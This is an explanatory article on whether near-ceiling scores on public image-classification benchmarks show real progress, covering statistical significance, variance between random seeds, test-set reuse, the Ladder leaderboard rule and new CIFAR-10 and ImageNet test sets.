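# Whether near-ceiling accuracy on public image benchmarks signals real progress

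## Image benchmarks and how their scores reached the ceiling

An image benchmark is a fixed public collection of labelled pictures that researchers use to compare image-recognition methods. Most of these benchmarks test image classification, in which a method assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits, a thousand kinds of object, or four possible findings on a brain scan. Neural networks have led the field since 2012, and on many benchmarks they now classify 98 or 99% of pictures correctly. Researchers still publish new records on the same collections, often beating the previous one by a tenth or two of a percentage point. They disagree about how much of the improvement in scores is progress in recognising images and how much reflects the peculiarities of a few widely used datasets.

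### How a benchmark produces a score

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, such as identifying a digit; a dataset divided into training and test images; a metric; and a leaderboard, which publicly ranks methods by score. In many papers, a table comparing the new method with older ones serves as the leaderboard, and authors call the top method "state of the art". Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the format to DARPA, the American defence research agency. After years of unmet promises about machine translation and object recognition, DARPA began in the late 1980s to set concrete problems, publish training data and score the results on data the competitors had not seen. Researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score.

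A competitor trains a model on the training images, using their labels, then runs the finished model on the test images and counts how often its answer matches the recorded label. With $n$ test images,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ a test image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is top-1 accuracy, and "accuracy" without further qualification means this. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient: an answer counts as right if the label is among the model's five best guesses.

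A benchmark score estimates how the model would do on new images from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka name three conditions under which the estimate is sound: the test images must have played no part in making the model, they must be independent draws from one source, and there must be enough of them. Even then, the estimate applies only to images from that source. A network's 99% accuracy on scanned digits does not establish how well it would read house numbers photographed from a car.

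### The climb on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional networks, or CNNs. A CNN slides small learned filters over the image. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, and the last layer gives each class a score.

MNIST, an early image benchmark, holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the best methods reach about 99.87%, or about thirteen errors on the test set. Researchers regard the benchmark as solved. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of animal and vehicle. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) gives its split as 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The Vision Transformer, a network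 that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other instead of sliding filters across the image, has also scored close to 100% on CIFAR-10. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reproduces results in which it scored 99.50% and a large CNN scored 99.37%, a difference of about thirteen test images.

ImageNet is far bigger. The full collection has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, but "ImageNet" in a results table nearly always means ImageNet-1k: 1,000 categories, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, in the figures of *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026). Researchers report their scores on the validation images, which therefore work as the test set. A yearly competition on this subset began in 2010, and Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lists its winners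 by top-5 error:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | hand-designed features, no deep network | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained human has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. The winners beat that rate in 2015, and the organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

ResNet's result came from its depth. It had up to 152 layers, while VGG, a strong entry of 2014, had about 19. Training sends a correction signal, the gradient, backwards through all the layers, and in a plain deep stack each layer can shrink it. ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which gives the gradient a path around the layers that shrink it. Birchfield demonstrates the effect on a toy network of 30 layers. Without these shortcuts, the gradient at the first layer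 was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of its size at the last, and with them the two were about equal.

The winning error fell by 11.8 percentage points from 2010 to 2012 and by only 1.3 from 2015 to 2017. The relative reductions were much closer, at 42% and 37%. The simplest reason to take small gains near the ceiling seriously is that they can remove a large share of the remaining errors. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99%, for example, halves the number of errors.

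Researchers kept using the dataset after the contest ended. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, call top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, though they judge about 12% of its labels incorrect. The CNN families are easier to tell apart on this stricter measure. *MAPS* (2026) lists the standard pretrained versions in a common software library: AlexNet at 56.5%, VGG-16 at 71.6%, DenseNet-121 at 74.4%, ResNet-50 at 76.1%, EfficientNet-B0 at 77.7% and ConvNeXt-Base, a later design, at 84.1%. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a transformer trained on ImageNet-1k alone, against 85.5% for the best earlier CNN. Networks pretrained on much larger image collections score higher still. One of them, EVA-02, is above 90%, according to *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025).

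Whether ImageNet scores are near their ceiling depends on the metric. PE-G, a current image network, has a top-5 accuracy of 98.5% but a top-1 accuracy of 89.2%.

### How small datasets got to 98%

ImageNet's most useful product may be the networks trained on it. A researcher with a few thousand medical scans rarely trains a CNN from scratch. The usual approach is to take a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, such as a ResNet or DenseNet, and replace its final 1,000-class layer with one that has an output for each class in the new task. The researcher then either freezes the backbone and trains only the new layer, or fine-tunes the whole network, usually changing the backbone's weights in much smaller steps so that training on a small dataset does not erase what it has learned.

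Birchfield tests transfer learning on a deliberately small problem, telling cats from trucks in CIFAR-10 photographs with fifteen training images of each. Averaged over eight runs, a small CNN trained from scratch gets 63.6%. The same network pretrained on aeroplanes and cars gets 69.5% with its backbone frozen and 76.7% with fine-tuning. A frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet gets 98.1%. Birchfield points out that ResNet-18 has an advantage because ImageNet includes cats and several kinds of vehicle. Even so, it reached a score that would count as near-ceiling with thirty images from the task, one new layer and no new method. Any further refinement could add less than two points.

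Specialised datasets show the same pattern. PlantVillage contains about 54,000 photographs of crop leaves in 38 classes of plant and disease, and researchers have reported accuracies above 99% on it since 2016. Two public collections of MRI images dominate research on brain tumours. The Figshare collection has 3,064 images of glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumours from 233 patients. The Kaggle collection has 7,023 images and adds a fourth class for healthy brains. In *Convolutional neural networks in brain disease diagnosis*, Nathea, Ghosh and Nisha (2026) compare twenty tumour studies in detail and urge caution about their high accuracies. The best accuracy is 98% or more in sixteen of the studies, and the lowest best accuracy among the twenty is 96.03%.

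These scores are also harder to compare with one another than MNIST scores. Several of the twenty teams made their own 80:20 split of the Figshare images, so accuracies reported for the same dataset can come from different test images. Such a split leaves about 613 test images, of which a network with 98.5% accuracy gets about nine wrong.

### Counting saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when new methods no longer produce distinguishable gains on it. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied how common this is in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They took 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, 2,447 of them in vision, from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. They plotted the successive best scores on each benchmark and kept only curves with at least five entries spread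 over at least a year. They then rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 and used a clustering algorithm to group the curves by shape.

Ott and colleagues examined 1,079 score curves from 654 benchmarks. Of these, 460 grew steadily, 241 stayed flat and then jumped, and 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off. They conclude that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly trend towards saturation.

The finding needs some qualification. It rests on 17% of the benchmarks in the collection; nearly half of the collection did not have three results from different dates. The rescaling also makes the best published score the top of every curve, so a benchmark stuck at 70% looks the same as one stuck at 99%. Ott and colleagues accordingly label the group "saturation/stagnation", and they allow that a curve may flatten because technique has stalled or because researchers have lost interest. Their example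 of steady growth is ImageNet. From a hand check of 365 papers, they also estimate that the website held about a third of all record-setting results, and a missing record can make a benchmark that is still improving look flat.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a newer count with a sharper definition, though for text benchmarks only. They require two things of a saturated benchmark: its top models are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores are close to the highest that anyone has observed. Where only the first holds, they speak of stagnation. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the gap that chance alone could produce:

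$$S = \exp(-R^2), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores, and $SE$, the standard error of their difference, shrinks as the test set grows. The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

The "about half" figure, however, depends heavily on how test-set size is counted. To stop a few huge test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace each test set's size with its square root, so 10,000 questions count as 100. This makes differences between models look more like noise. When they used the real sizes instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), so the comparisons between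 benchmarks are more reliable than the total. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the simple trend with age was too weak to rule out chance.

Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as a problem only when top models score close together because the benchmark can no longer separate them. If the benchmark is a fair sample of a well-defined task, similar scores near the limit may simply mean that the models have mastered the task.

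### Five claims a score can carry

Much of the quarrel over near-ceiling scores comes from people reading different claims into one number. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, arranges these claims as a ladder:

1. Numerical claim: the method's outputs obtained the stated score.
2. Comparative claim: the method beats named rivals under matched conditions.
3. Mechanistic claim: the proposed idea caused the gain, and not extra data, computing power or tuning.
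4. Generalization claim: the gain survives on new data and in independent tests.
5. Problem-progress claim: the real task is now done better, or people understand it better.

Each higher claim on the ladder needs its own evidence, and Qiu holds that a leaderboard normally establishes at most the numerical and comparative claims. Qiu's examples come from image restoration, such as sharpening coarse photographs or brightening dark ones, but the ladder does not depend on the type of task.

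*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% on ImageNet for a network with a frozen backbone and one trained layer on top, and presents it as a new state of the art. The score itself is easy to accept, but its lead over PE-G, which scored 89.22%, amounts to about 40 images out of 50,000. The winning network learned from two image collections, and a version that learned only from the developers' own collection scored 89.1%, just below PE-G. The lead therefore came with the added data, and crediting any other ingredient would require a comparison in which both networks learn from the same images. Birchfield's 30-layer experiment comes closer to isolating a cause, since its networks differ in little except the shortcut.

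Papers often claim more than their evidence supports. *ViT-5* cites a half-point lead over the best CNN as part of its "strong evidence" that the network could replace existing architectures, which is a claim about many tasks and datasets. The gap between evidence and claim is wider for a brain-tumour classifier that scores 99% on Figshare images, because the real task is diagnosis in a hospital, with other scanners and other patients.

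The remaining sections check these claims against the evidence, starting with the comparative claim, because a lead of 40 images in 50,000 may be due to chance.

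## How small a difference a test set can detect

A test set is a sample of images, and another sample of the same size would have given the same model a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays for this reason. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test images it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In about 95 out of 100 randomly sampled test sets, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy on images of that kind.

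Suppose we test two models on 1,600 images, the size of the test folder in the current release of the Kaggle brain-tumour collection. Model A makes 24 errors, an accuracy of 98.50%, and Model B makes 19, an accuracy of 98.81%. B leads by 0.31 percentage points, but the standard errors are 0.30 and 0.27 points, so each score is uncertain by about 0.6 points either way.

Scores near the ceiling look precise by this formula, since a model with 90% accuracy on the same images would have a larger standard error, 0.75 points. But such scores leave few errors, and the relative uncertainty of an error rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of errors. That is 20% for model A and 33% for a network with nine errors on the 613 test images of a typical Figshare split. An exact calculation puts that network's true accuracy between about 97.2% and 99.3%.

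### Comparing two models on the same images

One model can be detectably better than the other even when their error margins overlap, because A and B were tested on the same images. An unusually hard sample would have lowered both scores. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better, so the paired comparison uses only the images that exactly one model gets right.

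Say that A and B share 15 errors. Then A alone is wrong on 9 images, which favour B, and B alone is wrong on 4, which favour A. If the models were equally good, each of these 13 images would be a fair coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=9}^{13}\binom{13}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13} = \frac{2186}{8192} \approx 0.27$$

This is the exact sign test, which machine-learning researchers usually call the exact McNemar test. By convention, they call a difference significant when $p$ is below 0.05. Here, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven in about one comparison in four.

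Researchers rarely publish the number of shared errors, but the totals limit the possible values of $p$. If A and B shared no errors, the split would be 24 to 19 and $p$ would be 0.54. If B fixed five of A's errors and added none, $p$ would be 0.0625. B's lead is therefore not significant, however the errors overlap. The smallest significant split is six to zero ($p$ = 0.031), whatever the size of the test set. Six images are 0.4 percentage points on a test of 1,600 and about one point on a test of 613.

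Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, compared six tumour classifiers, from a compact CNN to transformers with over 300 million parameters. They scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the 1,600 Kaggle images, so the best and worst were about 18 images apart. Asare ran the exact McNemar test on all fifteen pairs and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. None of the differences was significant. On 1,675 images from another dataset, the same networks scored between 77.6% and 95.0%, and 12 of the 15 differences were significant. A test set of this size can therefore separate models that differ by many points.

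ImageNet's 50,000 validation images allow much finer comparisons, but the *Xray-Visual* network's 40-image lead over PE-G is too small to be statistically significant. For large counts, a lead is significant when it exceeds 1.96 times the square root of the number of images on which exactly one model is right. A lead of 40 therefore needs fewer than about 420 such images. Each network makes more than 5,300 errors, so they would have to share about 96% of them, which is very unlikely. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) cites earlier work showing that two networks trained by the same recipe disagree on about as many images as each gets wrong. In some of those disagreements both networks are wrong, but the lead would be insignificant if exactly one were right in even a tenth of them.

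### Training the same network again

The paired test compares two finished networks, but researchers usually want to claim that one method of building networks beats another. A method produces a different network every time it runs, because training starts from random weights, goes through the images in random order and often distorts them at random. A number called the seed determines all these choices. Asare trained each architecture with a single seed, so even a significant difference would have applied only to those trained copies.

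Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks, including CIFAR-10, and trained 200 times for each source. Redrawing the data changed the scores most, by about as much as the standard-error formula predicts for the size of the test set. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. The overall spread in scores was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

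Bouthillier and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers run each method once and accept any lead as large as the average published improvement. This procedure declared a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real improvements. They recommend repeating the comparison over many seeds and data splits, and preferring a method only if it wins at least 75% of the repeats. In the simulations, this rule cut false winners to about 5% and missed improvements to about 30%.

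Accuracy can vary surprisingly widely between random seeds. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained one small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, for thirty seconds each, and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%. Fifty runs on ImageNet, all starting from the same pretrained ResNet-50, ranged from 75.25% to 75.69%. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers would treat gaps of this size as publishable improvements, and concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

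Jordan's experiment contradicts that last conclusion, at least for networks trained until they stop improving. Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, the standard deviation was 0.15 points, and the gap between the best and worst runs was 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage was almost entirely specific to the images used to select them.

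The explanation is that some test images are borderline. Each test image $i$ has some probability $\varepsilon_i$ that a freshly trained network gets it wrong. For most images this is close to 0 or 1, but a borderline image may go either way with each new seed. Jordan found that errors on different images are almost independent, so that the variance of the accuracy is close to

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

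Test-set noise alone would give the networks' measured accuracies a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. After subtracting this noise, Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracies have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The estimate for ImageNet was almost the same.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also showed that the variance between seeds is about the error rate divided by $2n$. The formula is not exact for more classes, but on ten-class CIFAR-10 it gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points, close to the measured 0.15. Applied roughly to models A and B, it implies that the gap between them would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 images if both were retrained, which is nearly as large as B's lead of five images.

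Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two kinds of noise in a formula. If each method is trained $n_g$ times and every run gets its own fresh test images, the variance of the measured difference between methods A and B is

$$\sum_{g\in\{A,B\}}\frac{\sigma_g^2+\bar v_g}{n_g}$$

Here $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance in true quality between seeds and $\bar v_g$ is the noise from the test images. A larger test set shrinks only $\bar v_g$. In practice all runs share one test set, so adding runs does not average out the error from the particular images chosen, and five seeds on 1,112 images are no substitute for testing on 5,560 images.

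$\sigma_g$ depends on how the networks are trained. Knopov and Shvai analysed 1,000 runs of a small CNN that averages only 48.7% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.36 points across seeds. Test-image noise could account for only about a seventh of the variance, because a minority of seeds ended in clearly worse solutions. Jordan likewise found real differences in quality among networks that had trained only briefly. Near-ceiling networks have usually trained long enough to fall into Jordan's stable group, but a researcher can check this only by running several seeds.

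A few training runs are not enough to show that two methods are equal. Knopov and Shvai propose fixing a margin in advance and declaring two methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within it. For the small CNN, a margin of one point would require 33 runs per method to have an 80% chance of success, even if the methods were truly equal. They established equivalence between two training algorithms with ten runs each, but when they used only two of the ten pairs of runs, the test succeeded in about 4% of cases. The required number of runs grows with the square of the ratio of the spread between runs to the margin. By the same rule, Jordan's networks, whose accuracy varies much less between runs, would need about 40 runs per method for a margin of a tenth of a point, the size of many published gains.

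In two recent studies, a few seeds were not enough to establish a small difference. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained a Vision Transformer and a ResNet-50 on the brain-tumour images with five seeds each. ResNet-50 led on four seeds and the transformer on one, and the McNemar test found no significant difference on any of them. The average lead was 0.27 points, or three of the 1,112 test images. Sharma rightly says that this means no difference was detected, not that the networks are equal. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports a gain of 0.10 points over three seeds, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.62 to a gain of 0.82.

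Researchers can guard against reading too much into small gains by deciding beforehand what will count as an improvement. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) describes tests of two ways to combine several networks that classify photographs of the retina. Under a rule set in advance, a gain over a simple equal vote counted only if it averaged more than the noise between random seeds, 0.45 points, and was positive for all three seeds. Both combinations scored slightly below the equal vote, so neither met the rule.

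### How often a published lead could be luck

Most researchers do not apply such checks, according to the largest survey of the question in medical imaging. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. Of these, 126 concerned classification and 221 segmentation, in which a model outlines a structure such as an organ pixel by pixel. More than 80% of the papers set the best method's result in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test. The median lead of the best classification method over the runner-up was one percentage point, and the median test set held 500 images, so the typical lead amounted to about five images.

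Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability that the runner-up was in truth as good as the winner or better. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the reported accuracies of the winner and the runner-up, and let $c$, the "congruence", be the share of images that both get right. The winner alone is right on $x_1 = n(a_1-c)$ images, and the runner-up alone on $x_2 = n(a_2-c)$. The true shares behind these counts, $p_1$ and $p_2$, are unknown. Starting from the assumption that all values are equally likely, the counts lead to

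$$(p_1, p_2, 1-p_1-p_2) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(x_1+1,\; x_2+1,\; n-x_1-x_2+2)$$

The Dirichlet distribution describes how plausible each set of proportions is, given the counts. Christodoulou and colleagues drew many random samples from it and counted how often $p_1 \le p_2$. That share cannot exceed 50%, because the winner scored higher on the test set.

Model B beat model A with counts of 9 and 4, which makes the probability of a false claim about 9%. The sign test gave 27% because it instead measures how often two equal models would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction.

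They could make the estimate for only 43 classification papers, since the others lacked a separate test set, accuracies for two methods or the number of test images. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of these papers and above 30% in 58%. For segmentation papers, the shares were 53% and 25%. They calculate that a test set would need at least eight times the median number of images, or about 4,000, to support a one-point gain in accuracy.

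A claim with a probability above 5% of being false is poorly supported, but it may still be true. Even at 30%, the new method is probably better. The 86% figure also depends on an assumption about congruence that matters most near the ceiling. Few papers report congruence, so Christodoulou and colleagues measured it on twelve other medical tasks with five architectures and used the median, 0.67. But if two models are each right on more than 98% of the images, they must both be right on more than 96%. Where 0.67 was impossible, the researchers used the nearest possible value, which for accurate models means that the two share no errors.

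This substitution makes the results of accurate models look less certain than they are, because similar networks share many errors. For models A and B, it raises the probability of a false claim from 9% to 23%. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with congruences of 0.47 and 0.83 and reached the same conclusion. But when both accuracies are above about 92%, all three assumed congruences lead to the same substitution, so the repeated analysis does not test whether the conclusion for near-ceiling papers depends on the assumed congruence.

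Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The estimate accounts only for chance in the choice of test images, not for chance in the random seed or the habit of reporting the best of many results, both of which make false claims more likely. The basic finding does not depend on the assumed congruence. A lead of five images brings the probability below 5% only if the runner-up is right on at most one image that the leader gets wrong, so the two models would have to differ on no more than seven of the 500 images.

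Testing on several datasets helps only if the lead is consistent across them. In *Position*, Oh (2026) checked ten public leaderboards that average scores over many tasks or datasets, including language, vision and audio. For each pair among the top models, Oh tested whether the average lead was large compared with its variation from task to task, whether the leader won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it stayed ahead when a fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the comparisons failed at least one of these tests.

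### When halving the errors is a real gain

Halving the errors, as a step from 99.0% to 99.5% does, would matter for a system that reads millions of images. Whether a test can establish such a gain depends on the number of images and on how many new errors the better model makes. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in accuracy and $d$ the share of images on which exactly one model is right. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a paired test needs about

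$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d}{\Delta^2}$$

images. The table gives the result for three gains, depending on how many of the better model's errors are new ones that the older model did not make.

| Gain in accuracy | No new errors | Half its errors are new | All its errors are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.0% to 99.0% | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| 99.0% to 99.5% | 1,600 | 3,100 | 4,700 |
| 99.0% to 99.1% | 7,800 | 78,000 | 149,000 |

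On the 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, halving the errors from 100 to 50 is a real gain by any of these standards. It is significant even if the two models share no errors, and it is almost six times the spread that Jordan's shortcut predicts from retraining both. On 1,600 images, the same halving takes the errors from 16 to 8. If the new model makes no new errors, $p$ is 0.008. If four of its eight errors are new, it fixes 12 old ones and $p$ is 0.08. On 613 Figshare images, the errors fall from about six to three, which cannot be significant however the two models' errors overlap.

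Detecting the gap between models A and B would take about 6,500 images, four times as many as they were tested on, assuming the larger test set kept the same proportions of shared and new errors. Detecting a gain of a tenth of a point at 99% accuracy would take 78,000 images if half of the new model's errors are new. That is more than the ImageNet validation set and about eight times the size of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set. On those two smaller benchmarks, a gain that size can be convincing only if the new model also gets right nearly everything the old one did.

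## What happens when everyone uses the same test set

The error margins given so far assume that the test images played no part in making the model. Researchers can violate this assumption without training on a test image. They score each version of a network on the test set, keep the versions that do well and build the next ones from them. Each choice carries a little information about the test labels into the design, so the final score partly reflects how well the design suits those images. This is called adaptive overfitting. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are especially exposed to it because their test labels are public and anyone can compute as many scores as they like.

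### How much damage reuse could do

Suppose first that researchers fix $k$ models before any of them sees a test score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that any of the $k$ scores misses its model's true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

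When $k$ models are tested on the same $n$ images, the worst error in their measured accuracies grows very slowly with the number of models, like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. On 10,000 images, it is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for a hundred and 2.5 for ten thousand.

The bound no longer applies once someone uses earlier scores to choose a model. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attacker who never looks at an image. On a two-class test, the attacker submits $k$ lists of random labels, sees each list's score, keeps the lists that got at least half the labels right, and labels every image by a majority vote among them.

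On 10,000 images, the lists that are kept score about 50.4% on average. Each list's edge is tiny, but the lists are independent, so in the vote their edges add up while their random errors largely cancel. Blum and Hardt prove that the final list beats 50% by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Its accuracy on new images is still 50%, because it consists of coin tosses.

With $k = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the two formulas give about 2 points and 10 points, up to constants. The constants matter here because a rough calculation puts the gain from this attack at $0.23\sqrt{k/n}$, which is only about 2 points for 100 lists. A thousand lists add about 7 points and ten thousand add about 21, whereas ten thousand models fixed in advance would be off by at most 2.5 points.

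### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard rule that weakens the attack. The organiser keeps the test labels secret and records the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin $\eta$, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the competitor sees only the old best score.

The rule works because it reveals so little. Scores run from 0 to 1 and every record must improve on the last by about $\eta$, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ records. A competitor learns only when each record was set and its score. There are few enough such histories that the argument for models fixed in advance can cover every model that any history could lead to. Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score stays within about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true best score.

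That guarantee is loose. For 100 submissions and 10,000 images, it allows an error of 11 points, ignoring constant factors, which is about the same as the worst case without the rule. But the bound rises to only 13 points for a million submissions. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance among $k$ random lists.

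Organisers who don't want to choose a margin can use a second version, which requires a new submission to beat the previous best by one standard error of the paired difference. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few swaps among the top ten.

The Ladder can overfit severely when the test sample is small, according to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016). *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that when participants open several accounts, the number of test examples needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

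No organiser controls the scores on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. But Blum and Hardt note that analysts who use the test set only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best are in effect simulating the Ladder. This may partly explain why ordinary research does less harm than the attack, but it can't be the whole reason, because many published leads are too small to pass the Ladder. The typical lead of five images in 500 that Christodoulou and colleagues found in medical imaging would clear one standard error only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 25 images.

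### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Running old models on new test images directly measures the damage from reusing a test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals and paid crowd workers to check them.

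Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Each rank in the table is a model's position among all the models tested on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
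| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, no deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Some later papers cite these drops as proof that researchers had overfitted to the old test sets. Recht and colleagues conclude the opposite. They split the change in a model's error rate $L$ into three parts:

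$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the populations of images they came from. Sampling error is about one point either way on 10,000 images, far too little to explain the drop. The adaptivity term measures the harm from reusing the test set, and the distribution term measures how much harder images from $D'$ are than images from $D$.

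A model's accuracy may drop on new images because it was tuned to the old test set or because the new images differ from the old ones. Comparing successive models can separate these causes, since later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If tuning had inflated their scores, their gains would shrink on new images. Recht and colleagues found that the gains grew, with each point gained on the old test set corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

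The 1.7 is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that already scores 95% on the old images has little room left to improve there and more room on harder ones, so we should expect larger gains on the new set. Recht and colleagues account for this with a simple model, in which every image has a difficulty drawn from a bell curve and every network has a level of skill. In this model, the old and new accuracies fall on a straight line once each accuracy $\alpha$ is converted to $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, the point on the standard bell curve with a share $\alpha$ of the area to its left.

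On this scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their main table all drop by between 0.42 and 0.47, and the strongest drops no more than the weakest. A uniform increase in difficulty therefore explains the CIFAR-10 results without any extra overfitting by later models. On ImageNet the drop grows slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for PNASNet. The difference amounts to about 1.5 points of accuracy for PNASNet. Slight overfitting could explain it, or the new images could vary more in difficulty.

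Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the models' ranking and the gains between them intact. Their new test sets are also too small to check tiny leads. The best CIFAR-10 model's new accuracy of 95.5% has a margin of about a point either way, so the experiment supports the ranking of models whose scores are well apart but can't confirm a lead of a tenth of a point.

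### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that the drop in accuracy came from how people had selected the images. In their crowd task, each worker saw a grid of 48 images and marked those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who marked it. The main new ImageNet set matched the original on this measure, yet models scored 11.8 points lower on it. When the researchers instead took the ten most frequently selected images in each class, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. Both new sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

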